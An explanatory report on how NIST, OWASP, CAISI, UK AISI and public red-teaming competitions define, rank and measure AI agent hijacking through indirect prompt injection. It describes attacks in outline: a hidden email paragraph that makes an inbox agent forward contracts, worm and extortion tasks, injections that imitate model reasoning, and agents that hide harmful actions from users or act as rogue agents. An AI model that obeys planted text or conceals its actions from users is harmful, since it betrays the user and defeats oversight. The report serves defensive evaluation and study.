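# What government cybersecurity agencies and standards bodies say about AI agent hijacking

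## What agent hijacking is and how NIST and OWASP classify it

Agent hijacking is an attack on an AI agent, a language model connected to tools that let it take actions such as sending email or running code. The attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, a file or a web page, and the agent carries them out instead of its user's task. Since 2023, cybersecurity agencies in five countries, two government AI institutes and a non-profit foundation have between them defined the attack, tested for it, ranked it against other risks and advised organisations on how to manage it.

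The weakness behind agent hijacking is older than language models. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a post from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, explains that the problem arises whenever a system does not separate trusted instructions from outside data it should only process.

### One hijacking, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's inbox. The software around the model puts that request into a prompt, together with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of the available tools, such as tools for reading mail, searching files and sending messages. The model responds with a call to the mail-reading tool. The software runs the call and pastes the text of the emails into the next prompt. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes agents in general as working in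 this loop, in which the software prompts the model, acts on the output and feeds the result back in.

One of the emails is from a stranger. It includes a paragraph below an ordinary greeting, perhaps in white type on a white background, with instructions for AI assistants to find the user's contracts and forward them to a given address before summarising.

The model now receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's paragraph as a single text. Developers can label the emails and train models to give labelled text less weight, but nothing in the design guarantees that a sentence in the data won't work as a command. If the model treats the paragraph as part of the job, it outputs calls to the file-search tool and the sending tool, and the software executes them because the agent has permission to use both. The model then writes the summary, and the user may not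 notice anything wrong.

The attacker only had to send somebody an email, without guessing a password or exploiting a bug in the mail program. Security engineers call an agent in this position a confused deputy, a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using privileges the outsider lacks.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the model. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in material the model will read, as in the inbox example. Agent hijacking is indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take unintended, harmful actions. Someone who uses direct injection on a chatbot is usually working against the company that runs it, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that the victim of indirect injection is often the user.

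### The bodies and the standing of their advice

Most organisations that publish on hijacking are governmental. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the UK government's technical authority on cyber security, and has warned that the flaw behind prompt injection may never be fully fixed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods, standards and guidelines. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI systems and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The abbreviation has since changed again. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, published in October and November 2026, use CAISSI. The centre released its post on hijacking in January 2025, before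 the first name change, and the version updated that December carries the name CAISI.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research body separate from the NCSC. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend US government networks and critical infrastructure. CISA, the NCSC, the US National Security Agency and the Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies co-wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a publication from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC). One of its examples is a phishing email with a hidden prompt that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

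OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation best known for its ranked list of the ten worst security risks in web applications. Its GenAI Security Project now produces similar lists for AI.

The NIST and OWASP classifications are advisory. NIST states that its taxonomy is voluntary and creates no legal requirement, and a company does not break the law by ignoring an OWASP ranking.

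### NIST's taxonomy

NIST's main contribution is a vocabulary for adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine-learning systems. Its report on the subject, AI 100-2, sorts these attacks into classes and gives each an identifier. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024) based the report on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. NIST published an edition in January 2024 and a thorough revision in March 2025, when researchers from UK AISI and what is now CAISI joined as authors.

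The taxonomy separates predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, from generative AI. It sorts attacks on generative systems by the attacker's goal, access to the system, and knowledge of the model, and by the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens. The taxonomy lists four goals. An availability attack stops other people from using the system properly, an integrity attack makes it produce what the attacker wants, a privacy attack extracts restricted information, and a misuse attack bypasses the owner's limits on what the system may produce.

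| Attack | Stage | Access the attacker needs | Heading in NIST's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning: corrupting what a model learns from | Training | Control of some training data | Availability, integrity |
| Model poisoning: supplying a tampered model | Training | Control of the model's parameters | Supply chain |
| Direct prompt injection | Deployment | Query access: the attacker can type to the model | Availability, integrity, privacy, misuse |
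| Indirect prompt injection | Deployment | Resource control: the attacker can alter something the model will read | Availability, integrity, privacy |

Resource control, the ability to change a document or page that the model will later read, is the attacker capability that matters most for agents. An attacker who has it needs no account on the system and no contact with its user. NIST attributes the problem to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel, and compares it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

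Vassilev and colleagues give examples for each goal. To reduce availability, an attacker can plant text that tells a chatbot not to use its search function, or to complete a long, pointless task before answering. To compromise integrity, the attacker can make the model summarise a source wrongly or recommend a fraudulent product. They also class agent hijacking as an integrity attack, in which the agent performs the attacker's task instead of the user's or in addition to it. Their privacy example is almost the same as the inbox attack, with a model built into an email program forwarding messages to the attacker. The inbox attack therefore falls under both integrity and privacy, and they allow for attacks that combine the two. They also describe a worm, an email that instructs the model reading it to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts.

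The 2025 edition has a short section on agents. It says that agents inherit the weaknesses of the models inside them, but because agents can use tools, the same attacks can also let an intruder run code or take data out of the system where the agent operates. In March 2025, the edition described security research on agents as still in its early stages, and tests and competitions have since added a good deal to it.

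The 2024 edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found "no comprehensive or foolproof solution" for either kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition lists more defences. Developers can train a model to rank its sources of instruction by trust, run a second model as a detector, strip instructions out of third-party text, or mark that text so the model can tell it apart. The 2025 edition says none of these gives full protection and suggests that designers assume injection will happen to any model exposed to untrusted input. Designers can split the work among several models with different permissions, or let a model touch untrustworthy sources only through a narrow, well-defined interface.

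They are pessimistic partly because of a theoretical result they cite, which holds that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt will bring that behaviour out. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. The result doesn't show how hard the prompt is to find, and they still favour adversarial testing because it can make an attack require more resources than most attackers will commit. The other reason for their pessimism is the record of published defences. Researchers seldom try hard to break their own proposals, and defences that look powerful on release often fail soon afterwards against attacks their inventors had not foreseen.

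NIST does not rank anything or recommend how much risk is acceptable. It deliberately leaves aside how an organisation should decide whether to use a system given the risks.

### OWASP's two lists

OWASP has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications, which first came out in 2023 and was updated for 2025 and 2026. Its definition is looser than NIST's. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP counts any input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, whether it comes from an attacker or a legitimate user, and even if the change is accidental.

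OWASP lists "excessive agency" as a separate entry, which rose from sixth place in 2025 to third in 2026. It covers systems in which a model's unexpected or manipulated output can lead to a damaging action. OWASP names three causes, which are too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. All three apply to the inbox agent. It had a tool for sending mail and access to the contracts, neither of which a summariser needs, and it sent the contracts without asking anyone. Prompt injection caused the model to attempt the wrong action, which then succeeded because of excessive agency. Keeping the entries separate is useful because an organisation can limit an agent's agency even while prompt injection remains unsolved.

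In December 2025 OWASP added a Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explain that the project had already covered excessive agency but felt it needed to cover agent security in more depth. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a commentary by the security vendor Invicti that quotes the later LLM list at length, the LLM list covers a model as one component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model as an actor that has tools, keeps memories between sessions and triggers actions elsewhere.

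Agent goal hijack comes first on the agentic list and is close to what CAISI calls agent hijacking. (OWASP's press release, OWASP (2025), calls it "Agent Behavior Hijacking".) Some of the other entries describe what a hijacked agent might do next, such as misusing legitimate tools, abusing its identity and privileges, or running unexpected code. The more novel entries have little counterpart in a simple chatbot. Planted text that gets into an agent's memory can shape its behaviour long after the original email has gone. Forged messages between agents can misdirect a whole group of them, and one false signal can set off failures down an automated pipeline. A confident, polished explanation can lead a human supervisor to approve something harmful. The list also includes compromised third-party components and, in last place, rogue agents, which conceal things or act on their own initiative.

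The list comes with a principle, "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as granting an agent only the minimum autonomy it requires for safe, bounded tasks. The phrase adapts an old rule of computer security, least privilege, under which a program gets only the access its task needs. Least privilege would keep the inbox agent out of the contracts folder. Least agency also raises the question of whether software that reads strangers' emails should choose its own next step at all, or send anything before a person has looked at it.

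OWASP illustrates goal hijack with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on its user's email and documents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe it as a case of hidden prompts turning such assistants into silent channels for stealing data. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, another vendor's guide, classes it as "zero-click", meaning the victim need not open a link or approve anything, and gives its number in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities. EchoLeak is good evidence that the inbox scenario can happen in a widely used commercial product, though its CVE number does not show that anyone was harmed, because a flaw can receive one without ever being used against a victim.

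### How much the agreement of experts is worth

OWASP compiled the agentic list over more than a year from the contributions of more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology suppliers. A review board then evaluated it, with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI. The LLM list has always been based on the judgement of practitioners, who now number in the hundreds.

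Many people who attack and defend these systems for a living rank the same risk first, which is some evidence that the risk is real. A shared vocabulary also lets a bank, a software supplier and a regulator know that they are discussing the same attack. But NIST and OWASP did not reach their agreement entirely independently. Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy, and his co-author Hyrum Anderson of Cisco both sat on OWASP's review board. Security vendors also sponsor the OWASP project and contribute to its lists, and they have a commercial interest in which risks rank high.

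A vote also cannot establish how often attacks succeed or how often they occur. Measuring how often they succeed takes experiments like those CAISI and UK AISI have run. In August 2026, OWASP made its first serious attempt to measure how often they occur. For the new LLM list, project members collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, then built classifiers to sort them. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told the security company ReversingLabs that 6,639 of the records held enough detail to sort. According to Invicti, the final ranking gave three-quarters of the weight to the practitioners' vote and one-quarter to the incident records.

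On incident counts alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may well be right, but counts would also be low if attackers seldom tried, if victims seldom noticed, or if the people filing records listed the leaked data and not the planted email that caused the leak. The incident data don't show which explanation is correct. The count is also a weak test of the ranking if a high count would have confirmed it and a low count is taken as proof of strong defences. Invicti tells its readers that low counts mean the defences are working, which is more than the evidence supports.

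Practitioners voted misinformation, meaning confident false output, near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, so practitioners can misjudge what goes wrong. In the project's September announcement (OWASP (2026)), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgement and the record agree most clearly on excessive agency.

OWASP publishes incident counts, but they cover every kind of failure involving language models. The counts also can't be converted into rates, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many attacks they faced. OWASP also publishes periodic round-ups of notable cases. The one for early 2026 covered eight, according to the news site Claw Times, and in at least one of those, intruders used AI to attack government agencies, which is different from hijacking an agent.

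NIST's sections on prompt injection and agents don't estimate how often such attacks happen outside the laboratory, and the joint guidance from the five countries' agencies illustrates its main categories of risk with invented scenarios. CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, published in January 2026, gives no figures of its own. In it, CAISI asked developers and security researchers for case studies, for information on how the threats to agents had changed over time, and for ways to track the volume of agent traffic on the open internet.

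## Hijacking tests by the US and UK AI institutes

In its January 2025 post on hijacking, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, reported an experiment that measured how often an agent carries out planted instructions once it has read them. A team from UK AISI helped write the attacks. The agents ran on the upgraded October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting hijacking. Newer models have long since replaced it, so the percentages are out of date, but the findings about how to test an agent remain more relevant.

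### How AgentDojo scores an agent

CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates four environments: Workspace (email, calendar and cloud storage), Slack (office messaging), Travel (bookings) and Banking (payments). The agent gets a set of simulated tools in each, so any email it sends stays within the test.

Every scenario pairs a user task with an injection task, the harmful action that the planted text is meant to cause. In Workspace, for example, the user might ask who else is coming to a networking event, while the data contains a planted instruction to delete a file from the user's cloud drive. The attack succeeds if the agent deletes the file. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, which documents a version that runs on UK AISI's testing software, lists 40 user tasks and 14 injection tasks for Workspace. Pairing every user task with every injection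 task gives 560 scenarios, and the other three environments would add 384.

The scoring program checks the simulated environment afterwards, for instance to see whether the file is still there. Many AI tests use a second language model as the judge, but planted text that fools the agent could also fool the judge.

AgentDojo also measures how many user tasks an agent completes. On its public leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, completed 89% of user tasks without an attack and 77% under a well-known attack that claims priority over earlier instructions. The attack hijacked the agent only 7% of the time, which is less than the 12-point drop in completed tasks, so planted text can apparently spoil a task even when the agent doesn't carry out the attacker's action.

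These rates depend on the test set-up as well as the model. The same attack hijacked OpenAI's GPT-4o in 48% of scenarios on the leaderboard and in 31% when Inspect Evals ran the attack with different software around the model.

### From 11% to 81%

CAISI's staff first spent several days repairing and extending the framework. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), the public record of the modified code, lists bug fixes, the removal of some low-quality tasks and a connection to Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. Such repairs matter because a broken scenario can be counted as a failed attack, making a model look safer than it is.

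The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded against the upgraded Sonnet in 11% of cases. The previous version had done much worse against known attacks, so a reader who saw only the 11% figure might have thought the problem was nearly under control.

CAISI and UK AISI then red-teamed the system, attacking it with permission to find its weaknesses. They developed new attacks specifically for this model using a random subset of the Workspace user tasks, then tested them on Workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

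Holding tasks back matters because someone who plants text in an email can't know what the user will ask the agent to do that day, so an attack that worked only with the requests used to develop it would be of little use. The team developed the new attacks in a simulated office, but they also succeeded in the Slack, Travel and Banking environments. CAISI takes this to suggest that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of the target environment.

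A fixed list of attacks overstates security because the list stays the same while the models change. Developers can train against a public list, so a model's score may improve because it has become better at ignoring instructions in data generally, or because it has learned to recognise the listed attacks. Testers need new attacks to tell which has happened. Attacks from the old list succeeded against Sonnet in 11% of cases, while the best new attack succeeded in 81%. Real attackers, like the red team, can look for whatever works on a particular model. They could succeed more often than 81% of the time, since that figure comes from the best attack one team found in one exercise.

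The two institutes have not published the stronger attacks, according to Inspect Evals, so outsiders can't rerun the test that produced the 81% figure. But publishing them would have helped attackers and given developers another fixed list of attacks to train on.

### Why an average over tasks misleads

AgentDojo's original injection tasks include some fairly mild ones, such as sending a stranger a friendly email. CAISI added tasks closer to what a criminal would want:

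- **Running untrusted code.** The agent had command-line access to a sealed-off Linux system that stood in for the user's computer, and the planted text told it to download and run a program from an untrusted address. An attacker who manages this can go on to an ordinary cyberattack.
- **Mass data theft.** The agent was to send large amounts of the user's data, such as all of their cloud files, to an unknown recipient.
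- **Automated phishing.** The agent was to write a personalised email to everyone the user had a meeting with, including a link that supposedly led to meeting notes.

The agent frequently followed the planted instructions in all three categories.

CAISI then examined five injection tasks that varied widely in severity. The mildest was sending an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient. The others were running a malicious script, sending out a two-factor authentication code (the one-time code that protects a login), phishing the people the user was meeting that day, and carrying out a long extortion task. For the extortion task, the agent had to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and the sent message, and then send the user a ransom demand.

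The average success rate over the five tasks was 57%, which describes none of them well because some succeeded much more often and others much less. The malicious script task succeeded often and would have severe consequences. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often but would also do great damage. An agent that always sends the innocuous email and never runs the script would have the same 50% average over those two tasks as an agent that does the reverse, but the second agent would be less safe.

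A low attack success rate on a long task is also ambiguous. The extortion task requires many correct steps in a row, so an agent may fail because it resisted the attacker's instructions or because it made mistakes while following them. If mistakes were the cause, the attack could be more likely to succeed against a more capable model. CAISI's newer test, described below, helps to distinguish resistance from mistakes by also recording whether an agent completed part of the attacker's task.

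### What repetition does to the odds

Language models are probabilistic, so the same model can ignore a planted instruction on one run and follow it on the next. AgentDojo normally gives each attack a single attempt. But an attacker can easily send the same email again, so CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

That is a large rise, but much smaller than simple probability would suggest. If an attack has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

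1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 25 independent attempts has a 0.57 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.43^25. The chance that all 25 fail is less than one in a billion, so the expected success rate is almost exactly 100%.

The observed figure was 80% because 57% is an average over cases with different success rates. For example, five invented single-attempt rates of 95%, 90%, 70%, 30% and 0% also average 57%. After 25 independent attempts, the first four each rise above 99.9% and the last stays at zero, so the average is 80%. CAISI's actual rates may differ, and some of the resistance may come from particular user tasks rather than the injection tasks. But there must be a pattern of this general kind, in which repetition makes some attacks much more likely to succeed and barely helps others.

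A low success rate on a single attempt should reassure anyone running an agent only if the rate stays low over repeated attempts. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 72% chance of working at least once in 25 independent tries, and one that works 1% of the time has a 22% chance. An attacker could get those tries by sending 25 emails to one person, or one email to each of 25 people whose agents run on the same model. Repeated attempts give defenders more chances to notice the attack, but a real attacker can also change the wording between attempts, which might work where repeating the same text does not.

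### DeepSeek in 2025 and GLM-5.2 in 2026

In September 2025 CAISI moved from testing a method to comparing developers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Hijacking was one part of the 19 benchmarks. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away the user's login credentials.

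A ratio doesn't show how high either rate was, since 12% against 1% and 60% against 5% are both twelvefold differences. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, a news report on the evaluation, gives one pair of absolute figures. DeepSeek's R1 tried to send out two-factor codes in 37% of tests, and the US models were not immune, trying to do so in 4%.

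President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the findings as proof of American dominance. This political setting is no reason to dismiss a gap of this size, but the comparison could be more informative. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own machines. Only one of the four American models, gpt-oss, is open in this way, and the headline ratio doesn't show its individual result.

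CAISI has since built a private test called HijackEval and used it for NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from Z.ai, another Chinese company. HijackEval again uses a simulated workspace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and attacks each model in two ways.

One test uses 31 attacks collected from public sources. CAISI combined four malicious tasks with three places to hide them (an email, a calendar event and a document), picked the most effective attack on each model for each combination, then scored it on separate scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

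The other way to tailor attacks to a model is automated red teaming, in which software generates candidate attacks and searches for those that work. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of this than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. It had a perfect score against public attacks but did not match the strongest models once the attacks were tailored, which is consistent with the lesson of January 2025. The automated test used only one malicious task, one hiding place for the attack and five runs of the search, so NIST says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

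The comparison with American models also can't show how much of their lead comes from the models and how much from the safeguards around them. CAISI tested Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with their developers' system-level safeguards switched on, as the public gets them. These can include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for particular kinds of content. CAISI tested the open-weight models without such additions, as a company that simply downloaded them would run them. The comparison is still reasonable for a company choosing between these two options.

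Several other government assessments from 2026 cover subjects other than hijacking. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) measures capability and cost. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concerns how well a model can break into computer systems, as does CAISI's September report on the newer GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) mention that report alongside their own tests at Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. A model can be good at attacking computers but poor at resisting planted instructions, or the reverse.

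### How far the results apply to real systems

All these figures come from simulated offices and banks. The success rates assume that the agent has read the planted text, whereas a real email might end up in a spam folder. The red team could also see what the agent did and adjust its attack, while a real attacker may only learn whether the stolen data arrived. An attacker can often narrow this difference by getting access to the same model and practising on a home-made agent. The Workspace attacks also succeeded in the other three environments, which suggests that such practice would help.

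The January 2025 experiment tested only one model, with attacks made for that model, so 81% can't be taken as the rate at which AI agents in general are hijacked. But the Sonnet result is enough to show that a low score against known attacks does not establish security, because that takes only one clear counterexample.

The lack of protections outside the model is a more serious gap in the tests. A company might make its agent ask before sending anything to a new address, or give it no command line. Without a command line, the agent could not run the malicious script even if the model tried to. AgentDojo comes with some example defences, but Inspect Evals leaves them out of its version, and CAISI described testing defences against new attacks as future work. The January 2025 rates are therefore best read as showing how often this model would attempt the harmful action if nothing blocked it.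 How often those attempts would cause harm depends on the rest of the system.

That doesn't mean a company can assume its own protections work. Like Sonnet's 11% result, a filter's success against every known attack doesn't show whether it would stop new ones. Testing that requires people who are trying hard to beat it. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives this need for new, adaptive attacks as a reason for CAISI's later work with UK AISI on public competitions.

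## Public competitions to hijack AI agents

CAISI's 81% success rate came from one team attacking one model. In a public competition, hundreds of people choose which of many models to attack and win money when their attacks succeed. UK AISI has sponsored competitions run by Gray Swan, a security company founded by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University.

### The 2025 challenge

The UK AISI and Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 language models, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Participants shared $171,800 in prizes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-sponsored the event, and their models were among the targets. UK AISI and CAISI coordinated the judging. An AI system gave a first verdict, and human experts handled appeals.

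*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and a harmful goal for the attacker. Many do not involve hijacking. In one, a user types messages to a medical clerk agent to get another patient's records. In another, the attacker has to persuade a pharmaceutical sales agent to charge $350 for vials of insulin when the legal limit is $35. In both, the user is the attacker, and the test is whether the agent keeps to its rules. Other attacks use planted text, such as a log entry that leads an agent to change file permissions across a whole system.

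Every model failed in every type of scenario it faced. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect attacks 27.1%. The gap was widest for prohibited actions, the category closest to hijacking, where the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Some of the direct and indirect attacks had different goals, so differences in scenario difficulty may explain part of the gap.

The paper's overall success rate of 12.7% is per user session, while 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4% per attempt. A session can presumably include several attempts. If the 12.7% applies to all the successes, there were roughly 490,000 sessions, with three or four attempts in each on average. Gray Swan's write-up gives rates of 1.47% to 6.49% for the individual models, and no average of those could reach 12.7%, so the two sets of figures must measure different things. Comparing the 12.7% with another study's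 per-attempt rate would overstate the agents' vulnerability almost fourfold.

### A benchmark made from the winning attacks

Zou and colleagues turned the successful attacks into a benchmark called ART, for Agent Red Teaming. They filtered the attacks with a stricter AI judge, kept up to five for each combination of model and scenario, and ran the resulting 4,700 attacks against 19 models. With one try per scenario, the attacks made agents break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Within 10 to 100 tries, most agents broke their rules in nearly all scenarios. Two of the models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, were not in the competition, so nobody had written any of these attacks for them.

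These rates are far higher than the competition's because every attack in the benchmark had already worked at least once, while the competition's rates include participants' failed attempts. The benchmark rates show how often an attacker with a good collection of attacks could succeed.

Newer models soon did better. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from late 2025 on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. Attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, while rival models had rates as high as 92%. (If the attempts had been independent, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded 99% of the time, so here too some scenarios resisted repeated attempts.) In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model,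 Anthropic explained that it had stopped using ART because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Those scores show progress only against the attacks of spring 2025.

### Attacks that hide from the user

Gray Swan's next competition, first held in late 2025, covered only indirect injection. Staff from CAISI, UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the resulting paper, published in March 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, each a single try at one of 13 models in one of 41 scenarios. Of these, 8,648 succeeded. The overall success rate was therefore 3.2%, although it would be 12.8% if the paper counted only the attacks that participants submitted for judging.

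Some agents used tools for tasks such as shopping or healthcare, some worked on code, and some operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains text the attacker wrote to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The user would then miss the deadline without knowing anything had gone wrong.

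The competition required an attack to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply, since users tend to read the reply and not the long log of what the agent did. A program checked the action and a language model scored the reply, except in seven scenarios that used only the program and two that used only the language model.

Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of attempts) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). Both rates are lower than the rate of harmful actions because a successful attack also had to meet the concealment rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the rule in roughly half of those cases. Only about a quarter of Opus 4.5's harmful actions met the rule, so it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

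Even with the concealment rule, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. (The paper leaves four scenarios from a trial round out of its results.) This took about 12,000 attempts, or around 200 for each success. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of working attacks.

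The more successful techniques included text that imitates the model's own reasoning, orders to suppress safety checks, and promises of reward or threats of punishment. None of these worked in more than about 4% of attempts. Some individual attacks were much more versatile. One group of 63 nearly identical texts presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel, and worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

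### Why attacks on robust models work on weak ones

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer, meaning that an attack written against one model also works on another. They re-ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on other weak models 25% to 64% of the time but never on Opus 4.5.

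The likely reason is that weak models fall for simple tricks that developers have already trained robust models to resist. An attack that works on a robust model has to exploit a weakness that this training didn't remove. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that this is a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that weaker models have it too. But the pattern doesn't prove that the models share one flaw, because an attack that works on a robust model will usually work on a weaker one whatever the reason. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on others, which may make transfer look more common than it is.

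The same asymmetry appeared in the 2025 challenge, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about that competition, Zou estimates that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models. A company that runs a cheaper, weaker model therefore can't count on attackers ignoring it, because they may be able to reuse attacks developed on a stronger one. The same planted text could also hijack agents from several developers at once.

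### Capability and robustness

Both competitions found only a weak link between a model's capability and its resistance to hijacking, so the problem may not shrink without special effort as models become more capable. In 2025, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates, and GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust.

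Dziemian and colleagues found that models with higher scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, were slightly harder to hijack, but the correlation was not statistically significant (−0.31, p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the comparison could easily miss a moderate link, so it is weak evidence that capability makes no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, more capable models were harder to hijack, with attack success falling from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. How a developer trains its models seems to matter more than how capable they are.

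### What pushes the rates up or down

Several features of the 2026 competition made hijacking easier than it would be in practice. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and got immediate feedback. Real attackers rarely have these advantages. The agent always read the planted text, and the organisers asked developers to switch off any filters around their models.

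Most of the models ran with reasoning turned off, so they did not work through a problem before acting, which probably raised the rates too. In the transfer tests, attacks succeeded against Kimi K2 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it. Anthropic's later tests of Opus 5 in computer-use tasks found a proportionally larger difference, with attacks succeeding 3.57% of the time without reasoning and 0.18% with it, though Opus 5 did slightly worse with reasoning in a difficult coding test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of three models that kept reasoning on in the competition, so this setting doesn't explain why it came last.

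Other features of the competition lowered the rates. Attackers could plant text in only one place and could not follow up after the agent replied. Under the concealment rule, many harmful actions counted as failures. The rates also average over beginners and experts, and a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That is reasonable in terms of what the attackers knew, but a skilled attacker who did not need to hide the action could well succeed more often.

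Participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and this uneven effort could have raised or lowered a given success rate. But most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the success rate had no clear relationship with the number of attackers. The ranking of models is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

The organisers also have commercial interests. Gray Swan's *Latest News* advertises Shade, an automated attack tool, and Cygnal, which monitors and protects AI systems, and names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform. Gray Swan benefits if hijacking looks like a serious problem, and the developers benefit if their models rank well. Anthropic proposed the indirect-injection competition, and its models did best in it. But the ranking would have been hard to rig, because participants did not know which model they were attacking, a program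 checked for the harmful action in nearly every scenario, and both government institutes received the full data. Commercial interests could more easily have affected which scenarios the organisers chose and which figures they publicised.

### The 2026 rounds and current models

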